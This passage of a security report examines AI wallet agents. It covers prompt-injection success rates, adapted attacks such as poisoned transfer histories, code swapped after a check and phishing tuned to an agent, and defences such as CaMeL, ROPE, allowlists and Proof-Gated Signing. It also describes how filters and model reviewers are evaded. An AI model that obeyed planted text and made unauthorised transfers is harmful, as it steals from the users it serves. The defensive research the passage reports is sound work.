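Newer models can still react badly to false news. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three current low-cost models a position in one stock and showed them a fake headline. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash all sold everything. The models did the same when shown the text of a real hoax, a press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. When the researchers put 400 agents that traded like these models into a simulated market, the headline caused a crash in every run. Crashing a token with very little liquidity in its pool would take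 far fewer sellers than crashing a stock.

### Injection rates for recent models

AI developers report some injection tests in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. The most detailed recent figures are for Anthropic's Claude models, and several of them come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
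|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
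| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also reports rates as high as 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The two Gray Swan tests may not have used the same attacks, so the fall from 33.6% to 2.0% shouldn't be read as a direct measure of progress. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is more reliable.

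Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, though zero failures in 129 independent trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. Anthropic had reported in June 2026 that its larger Mythos 5 model had the best score to that point on a Gray Swan benchmark, and it has released newer models since.

Models have become much harder to hijack with planted instructions, but the failure rate still depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 had no failures in one of its two test environments and a failure rate of 78.6% in the other. A wallet agent that reads token names through a narrow tool might be closer to the coding environment, but nobody has published a test of this.

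### What does a success rate count?

The scoring method alone can noticeably change the measured attack success rate. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as general computer agents, without wallets, and scored their runs in two ways. A language model read each record and judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. Separately, software checked for concrete evidence of harm, such as a changed file. The average success rate was 19.6% according to the language model and 15.4% according to the software check.

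Testers have even more ways to define a successful attack on a wallet agent. They could count cases where the agent mentions the attacker's request approvingly, proposes the transaction, has it signed by the wallet, or loses money. The rate of proposals measures how easily the model is misled. The rate of completed transactions also depends on any checks between the model and the signing key, so an easily misled model with a strict wallet could score better than a more resistant model with no checks.

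Most of these tests used attacks written in advance. LivePI's email, file and web page attacks came from ten templates that its researchers had picked from 77 in trial runs. A real thief can reword an attack until it works. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) found that email agents could handle existing phishing emails safely but remained vulnerable to emails that an automated method had adapted to their behaviour. Four of the nine agents in the main test detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45% of the malicious requests.

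A low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that an agent would resist a determined thief. An attacker with access to the same model can practise in private and use only the text that worked, so the first attempt the victim's agent sees may follow many failed ones.

The number of attempts matters for the same reason. Opus 4.5's rates of 4.7% and 63% are for the same kind of attack with different numbers of attempts. For on-chain text, the rate after many attempts is probably more realistic, because sending another token or memo costs little and address poisoners already target the same wallets repeatedly.

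### How a low rate adds up

Suppose an agent falls for 0.5% of the attacks that it reads, and it reads one a day. Both numbers are invented. If each encounter is independent and has the same chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* encounters is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

| Attacks read | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 30 | 14.0% |
| 100 | 39.4% |
| 365 | 84.0% |

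An agent that withstands 99.5% of attacks would thus probably lose money within a year. Only attacks count as encounters here, so thousands of harmless token names would not add to the risk. Nobody knows how often wallet agents encounter planted instructions on a blockchain today, and it may be almost never.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. From Opus 4.5's 4.7% rate for one attempt, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The likely reason is that some tasks or attacks are much easier than others, so an attacker who has failed many times is probably facing a hard case, and repeating the same text will usually fail again.

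Adaptation pushes the other way, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt.

The risk of large-scale losses also depends on whether wallets share a model. Suppose the agents running 1,000 wallets each read the same malicious text once, with a 0.5% chance of falling for it. On average, five will fall for it. If they fail independently, at least one wallet will almost certainly lose money, but large-scale losses are very unlikely. If they all run the same model in the same way and always react alike, there is a 99.5% chance that no wallet loses anything and a 0.5% chance that all 1,000 are robbed.

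## Which defences hold when the agent has been misled?

An agent that resists 99.5% of the attacks it reads can still lose money within a year, so its owner needs defences that work after the model makes a mistake. Developers can limit what the model reads and what outside text can influence, or check the transaction before the wallet signs it. Transaction checks matter more once the model is wrong, because they don't depend on its reasoning. But no check catches every harmful transaction, and the strictest ones also block legitimate transactions.

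### Filters and labels

Dropping free text works well when the task doesn't need it. Otherwise, developers can filter or label the text, but standard tests often make these methods look more effective than they are.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on agents that did simulated banking, Slack and travel tasks. It used the fixed attack from AgentDojo, a common benchmark, and then attacks adapted to the defended agent. The table shows how often each kind of attack succeeded against GPT-4o mini behind three text filters. With no defence, the adapted attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time.

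| Filter | Fixed attack | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

PIGuard and ProtectAI also cut the agents' success on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed text that the agents needed. Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's words, was one of the weaker defences. Models newer than GPT-4o mini may depend less on these defences. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time without any defence.

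The filters did worst when the user let outside text determine what the agent should do, for example by asking it to complete a to-do list on a web page. On those tasks, the adapted attacks got past each of the three filters about half the time. The attacker's text doesn't have to look like a command, because the agent is already looking for things to do. A wallet agent told to find good returns probably has a similar weakness.

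Identifying tokens by contract address solves a different problem. It exposes counterfeits, but not a false price or transfer record.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't depend on recognising malicious text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL uses two language models. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the NFTs in a wallet and then pay Alice 50 USDC.

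1. A planning model sees the request and a description of the available tools, but nothing from the blockchain. It writes a short program that fetches the NFTs, requests a summary and pays Alice.
2. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the NFT descriptions and writes the summary.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of which values came from outsiders, and can apply security rules to each tool call.

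A malicious description could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add another payment, because the planning model finished the program before the agent fetched any NFTs.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo tasks divided among small teams of agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all of the improvement. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test provides little evidence of how much CaMeL would add to a current model. It might still help against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

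In each of the few attacks that succeeded, one agent included outside text in its instructions to another, whose planning model then treated the text as an order. Bankr's software similarly treated Grok's reply as an order. A modified version, multi-CaMeL, passes outside text through a separate channel that the second planning model can't access, and no attack in the test succeeded against it.

CaMeL makes agents less capable. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *ToolFence* (2026) also found it much slower than simple filters. The planning model has to anticipate every step before it sees any data, which is easier for a payment than for a search for promising new tokens.

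A fixed plan also doesn't protect the data that passes through it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan but could still trick the agent into taking a harmful step that the plan already allowed, such as clicking an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. A wallet agent would have the same weakness if its plan was to pay the address in the last outgoing transfer. A poisoned history would supply the attacker's address, and the agent would pay it while following the plan exactly.

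### Tracing where an address came from

Two newer designs check the origin of important values, such as a payment's recipient. One is *ROPE*, by Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in which a model reads the user's request before the agent looks at anything else. The model decides whether each value may come from the request, from a source the user named, or from the user's own protected records. Ordinary software then enforces those rules. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, attacks succeeded 0.2% to 0.3% of the time, and the agents kept up to 84% of their usual task success.

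*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes a defence that does not use a separate set of rules for each task. It mainly accepts recipients that the user named or that arrived in a field reserved for identities, such as an email's sender, and it rejects most addresses that appear only in free text. In tests on three models, AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against it.

ROPE and SPILLWAY both assume that outsiders can't write in the trusted fields, but on a blockchain they often can. ROPE's examples of protected records include a log of the user's completed transactions. A bank's log might qualify, but a wallet's transfer history doesn't, because strangers can add to it. SPILLWAY has a similar gap, since a poisoned history puts the look-alike address in a sender or recipient field. A developer could probably adapt either design by accepting only addresses that the user supplied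 or paid in a transaction signed with the wallet's own key, but nobody has published a test of that.

The table rates these defences against each of the three routes to harm. The ratings are inferences, because the tests used office, shopping and similar tasks, not tasks involving wallets.

| Defence | Planted instructions | False data | State effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping free text | Stops any in the dropped fields | Stops only lies in those fields | No help |
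| Shortening or filtering text | Partial | Little help | No help |
| Marking the text's origin | Partial, and weak in tests | Might prompt some doubt | No help |
| Identifying tokens by contract address | No help | Exposes counterfeits | Helps only if somebody has vetted the listed tokens |
| CaMeL | Stops them from adding actions | Needs extra rules about data | No help |
| ROPE and SPILLWAY | Stop most payments to addresses from untrusted text | Fail if the attacker can write in a trusted field | No help |

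### Checks before signing

The last column is mostly empty because an agent can read everything correctly and still buy a token it can't sell. A check on the transaction can sometimes prevent this. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends putting fixed rules, such as spending caps and approved recipients, as close to the wallet as possible. Other software can handle questions of judgement, such as whether a recipient is appropriate, and refer doubtful cases to a person.

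An allowlist stops a payment to an unlisted recipient whether the model followed an instruction, relied on a false record or simply made a mistake. It doesn't stop a bad trade through a listed exchange, and a listed contract can become dangerous if somebody replaces its code. In a survey, Alqithami argues that an agent that signs on its own needs more than allowlists and caps. According to the survey, the worst failures occur when an attacker compromises the agent, the rules and the signing system together, perhaps because the three share credentials.

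A spending limit restricts the loss even if the attack goes undetected. It works best as a fixed amount, because a worthless airdrop can inflate a limit based on the size of the portfolio. Simulation can reveal a transaction that would empty the wallet, or a token that currently can't be sold, but not what will happen if the contract changes later.

A second model can check whether the transaction fits what the user wanted. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) combined such a reviewer with simulation and fixed rules in *ChainClaw*, then tested the system with parts removed. On a task in which somebody told the agent to drain the wallet, the complete system had a safety score of 1.00. The score fell to 0.65 without simulation, 0.60 without the reviewer, and zero when both the reviewer and the rules were removed. This supports using several checks together, but the benchmark had only seven tasks,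 and the complete system got a perfect score on all of them. The agents also never sent the risky transactions, so the test couldn't show what happens when conditions change after the check.

Human approval can catch a payment that makes no sense if the person sees what the transaction actually does. In Wei and colleagues' study, 12 participants rated the system much safer than an ordinary agent, but their ratings don't show whether they would have noticed an attack. Even an attentive person may approve too much if the wallet displays accurate details of the wrong kind of permission.

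### A permit that looks right

*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this problem. A buyer tells an agent to pay a coffee shop up to 25 USDC by Friday. The wallet then receives a request to sign a permit that names the shop, the right token, the exact amount and a Friday deadline.

Everything on the screen matches the order, but the deadline only limits when somebody can submit the permit. After that, the approval has no end date, and the shop can send the money to any address. A thief who steals the shop's key a month later could take the 25 USDC. You et al. suggest that the wallet should display "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever".

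To test which checks would detect a transfer that broke a buyer's terms, the researchers generated 2,130 signed transactions and permissions, each paired with terms the buyer had supposedly approved. When they ran attacks against these on a local blockchain, 1,680 of the 2,130 allowed such a transfer.

| Check | Harmful permissions accepted, of 1,680 |
|---|---|
| Simulation of the intended payment | 840 |
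| Simulation, plus a check for leftover approvals | 630 |
| Address allowlist and amount checks, modelled on the wallet Safe's guards | 646 |
| Closure, the researchers' own checker | 0 |

Simulation often failed because a new approval doesn't change any balance. Closure works out what anyone who holds a signature could do with it, including who could receive money, how much in total and when. It accepts the signature only if every possibility fits the buyer's terms. It also accepted all 450 harmless permissions, whereas the guard modelled on Safe's refused 108.

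The perfect score should be treated with some caution because the same researchers wrote the checker and most of the attacks. They also chose which mistakes to include, so the share of real permissions that simulation misses may not be half. The result for permits is more general, because no amount or deadline makes an ordinary permit safe under the researchers' definition. Closure therefore rejects nearly all ordinary permits, along with ordinary approvals. This suits an agent that pays known shops, because it can use payment formats that fix the recipient, amount and time. It would be awkward for a trading agent, since many exchanges need an approval.

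### How Proof-Gated Signing works

Ghosh, whose tests of live wallet agents are described above, designed a guard for changes that happen after a transaction is checked. While a signed transaction waits to run, an attacker may move a price, replace the code behind a proxy or raise a token's transfer fee. Ghosh calls these changes state drift. Because of them, a simulation that was accurate when the guard ran it can be wrong by the time the transaction runs.

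In Proof-Gated Signing, the guard controls the signing key, so the agent can't sign on its own. Each proposed transaction goes through five steps:

1. The guard simulates the transaction on a copy of the current chain. It records the changes in the wallet's balances, any leftover approvals and any change in who owns the wallet's contracts.
2. It applies fixed rules. It refuses payments to people who aren't on a list of payees, leftover approvals for untrusted contracts, changes of ownership, and movements of tokens that have no known price.
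3. It checks the loss. A solver, which is a program that searches for counterexamples, looks for any prices within 0.5% of the current ones at which the transaction would lose too much.
4. It derives bounds on the result. No more may leave the wallet than in the simulation, and at least 99% of the simulated amount must arrive. The solver has to prove that every result within these bounds would pass the loss check. If it can't, the guard tries again without the 1% allowance, and refuses if that fails too.
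5. The wallet, which is itself a contract, runs the transaction and checks the bounds in one indivisible operation. If the result falls outside them, the network cancels everything except its fee.

The loss check uses two amounts, both in dollars:

L = value sent − value received − payments to approved payees

V = value sent − payments to approved payees

With the settings in Ghosh's tests, a transaction passes if L ≤ 0.03 × V + $25. The 3% leaves room for ordinary trading costs. A session budget also limits L plus all earlier losses in the session to $5,000.

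Suppose an agent wants to swap 10,000 USDC for wrapped ether, a token that tracks ether's price. USDC is worth $1 and ether $2,500. In the simulation, the wallet receives 3.96 wrapped ether. At the worst prices for the wallet, USDC is worth 0.5% more and ether 0.5% less.

| Case | Wrapped ether received | Loss (L) | Largest loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated result, current prices | 3.96 | $100.00 | $325.00 |
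| Simulated result, worst prices | 3.96 | $199.50 | $326.50 |
| Lowest result within the bounds, worst prices | 3.9204 | $298.00 | $326.50 |
| Fake exchange that returns 1% of the fair amount, current prices | 0.04 | $9,900.00 | $325.00 |

The guard would sign the honest swap, because even the lowest result within the bounds passes. If an attacker then moved the price so that the wallet would receive only 3.5 wrapped ether, the wallet contract would cancel the swap. The fake exchange would fail at the third step, before the guard signed anything.

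Traders already use a simpler protection, a minimum amount that a swap must return. But the agent usually sets that minimum, and a misled agent may set it to zero. The minimum also covers only one token in one trade, so it wouldn't stop a small extra transfer to a thief in the same transaction.

### What did the guard stop?

Ghosh tested the guard on 260 scripted scenarios, made up of ten versions each of 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of honest activity. The scripts supplied the transactions, so the results measure the checks and not how easily an attack misleads a model. Ghosh counted a scenario as harmful if, without any defence, money reached the attacker or disappeared, or the wallet lost control of a contract it owned.

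| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented, of 140 | Honest scenarios completed, of 120 | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation with policy checks | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

The allowlist's lead over simulation depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Simulation missed all 50 harmful scenarios in which the attacker changed something after the check, but stopped 81 of the other 90. The allowlist stopped all 90, but most of those attacks used contracts or recipients that weren't on the list. The allowlist would score worse on a suite with more attacks through well-known exchanges.

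Proof-Gated Signing prevented the attacker from profiting in all 50 scenarios with a late change. In 40, the wallet contract cancelled the transaction. In the other ten, an attacker who could read the bounds looked for a way to profit within them and found none. That result depends on the size of the trades and the 1% allowance, so an attacker might find a small profit under other conditions.

An independent audit of Ghosh's first draft found a serious gap. The guard recorded the amount the agent meant to send as the amount paid, although a token's owner could take part of it as a fee. Ghosh then added a check on how much the payee receives. Without that check, the guard missed all ten scenarios in which the owner raised the fee after the simulation.

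### Why did a clean simulation mislead the reviewer?

Ghosh also tested a model reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, on 120 of the scenarios, 60 of which were attacks. Given the user's task and the decoded transaction, the reviewer prevented 58.3% of the attacks, while Proof-Gated Signing prevented 93.3% of the same attacks. Adding the simulation's results changed which attacks the reviewer caught, but its overall rate stayed at 58.3%.

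| Attack | Stopped by the reviewer alone, of 5 | Stopped with the simulation, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake exchange | 1 | 5 |
| Exchange whose owner replaces its code after the check | 3 | 0 |
| Trader who moves the price just before a swap | 5 | 4 |
| Token whose owner raises the fee after the check | 0 | 0 |
| Fake bridge | 0 | 0 |

The simulation helped with the fake exchange because it showed the wallet getting almost nothing back. It made the reviewer's decisions worse when the exchange's owner planned to replace the code later. The simulation ran on the old code and showed a fair trade, which the reviewer apparently took as evidence that the transaction was safe. The reviewer approved two of the five versions without the simulation and all five with it. Five cases are too few to measure the effect, but the explanation makes sense. A developer could warn the reviewer when a contract's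 owner can replace its code, though Ghosh didn't test this.

The reviewer caught a risk that the simulation couldn't show. It blocked all five swaps that were open to a last-minute price change because the agent had set no minimum return, but it also blocked all five honest swaps with the same setting. So the reviewer can be a useful extra check on risky choices, but it is too unreliable to be the only one.

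### What gets past Proof-Gated Signing?

Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, so the 93.6% figure doesn't estimate how well the guard would do against real thieves. Ghosh also didn't measure how often harmful changes happen between a check and a real transaction. If such changes are rare, the guard's advantage over simulation would be much smaller.

All nine failures were slow losses. The agent kept using the attacker's exchange, which took about 1.8% of each swap, within the 3% limit. The session budget eventually stopped the swaps, after the attacker had gained $4,530 to $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a guard. The budget resets each session, so a patient attacker could take more.

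The guarantee doesn't cover NFTs, because the guard has no price for them, or permit signatures, because they aren't transactions. A wallet would need a separate check for those, and Closure could provide part of it. The rule against tokens with no known price would also stop an agent from trading most new meme coins unless the owner added prices for them.

The guard refuses real bridges as well as fake ones, because a deposit to either looks like a loss. An owner who needs a bridge has to list it as an exception, and a mistake in that list could let a fake one through.

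### What do deployed wallets offer?

The controls that wallet makers describe in late 2026 are mostly allowlists and spending caps. *I-HITL* (2026) quotes the Agent Wallets documentation from Circle, which issues USDC. You et al. used MetaMask's published delegation contracts, which let an owner give an agent limited powers.

| Product | Limits on where assets can go | Limits on amounts | Other controls |
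|---|---|---|---|
| Cobo | Approved contracts, functions and inputs | Preset limits that a chat message can't change | A log of every attempt, including blocked ones |
| Circle Agent Wallets | Allowed and blocked addresses | USDC caps per transaction, day, week or month | An emailed code to change the limits |
| MetaMask's delegation contracts | Approved contracts, functions and recipients | A total or a repeating cap | Start and end times; a maximum number of uses |

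A wallet rule allowing payments only to known recipients could have stopped the DRB theft if the owner had set one. Bankr's current daily limit would also have blocked it. Ghosh modelled the allowlist in the scripted tests on the rules in many wallet products, so those products may also be vulnerable to changes made after a check. Cobo calls narrow contract allowlists the primary defence against prompt injection, but gives no test results.

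The settings can matter as much as the product. Circle's emailed code protects the limits only if the agent can't read the owner's email, and many personal agents can. For MetaMask's contracts, You and colleagues recommend combining a cap, a fixed recipient and an end date, and allowing only direct transfers. An agent that can also grant approvals could give one to the fixed recipient, which could then send the money anywhere. Repeating caps need care too, because a daily cap of $100 permits $700 over a week.

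### How many honest transactions do the checks refuse?

The allowlist in Ghosh's test blocked 20 of the 120 honest scenarios. All 20 were swaps that the list didn't cover, and half of them were unusually large. An owner can fix this kind of refusal by adding the exchange to the list, but each addition gives a misled agent another place to lose money. The model reviewer blocked about 15% of honest scenarios on its own and 2% when it also had the simulation.

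Proof-Gated Signing blocked three honest scenarios, all swaps of roughly $100,000 or more. They cost 2.2% to 2.6%, under the limit, but could have exceeded it at the worst prices the guard checked. The extra checks increased the computation the network charges for by a median of 46%. That came to about $1 per transaction at moderate fees and the ether price Ghosh assumed.

The guard refused more honest transactions in longer sessions. In five sessions of 40 random honest transactions each, it passed 183 of 200. Nine of the 17 refusals occurred because ordinary trading costs had used up the session budget. This happened in three sessions, after as few as 23 transactions. When exchange prices drifted away from the guard's fixed price list, only 155 of the 200 passed. Ghosh suggests letting the budget grow with trading volume. That would help a busy honest agent, but it would also let a slow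 drain take more before the guard stopped it.
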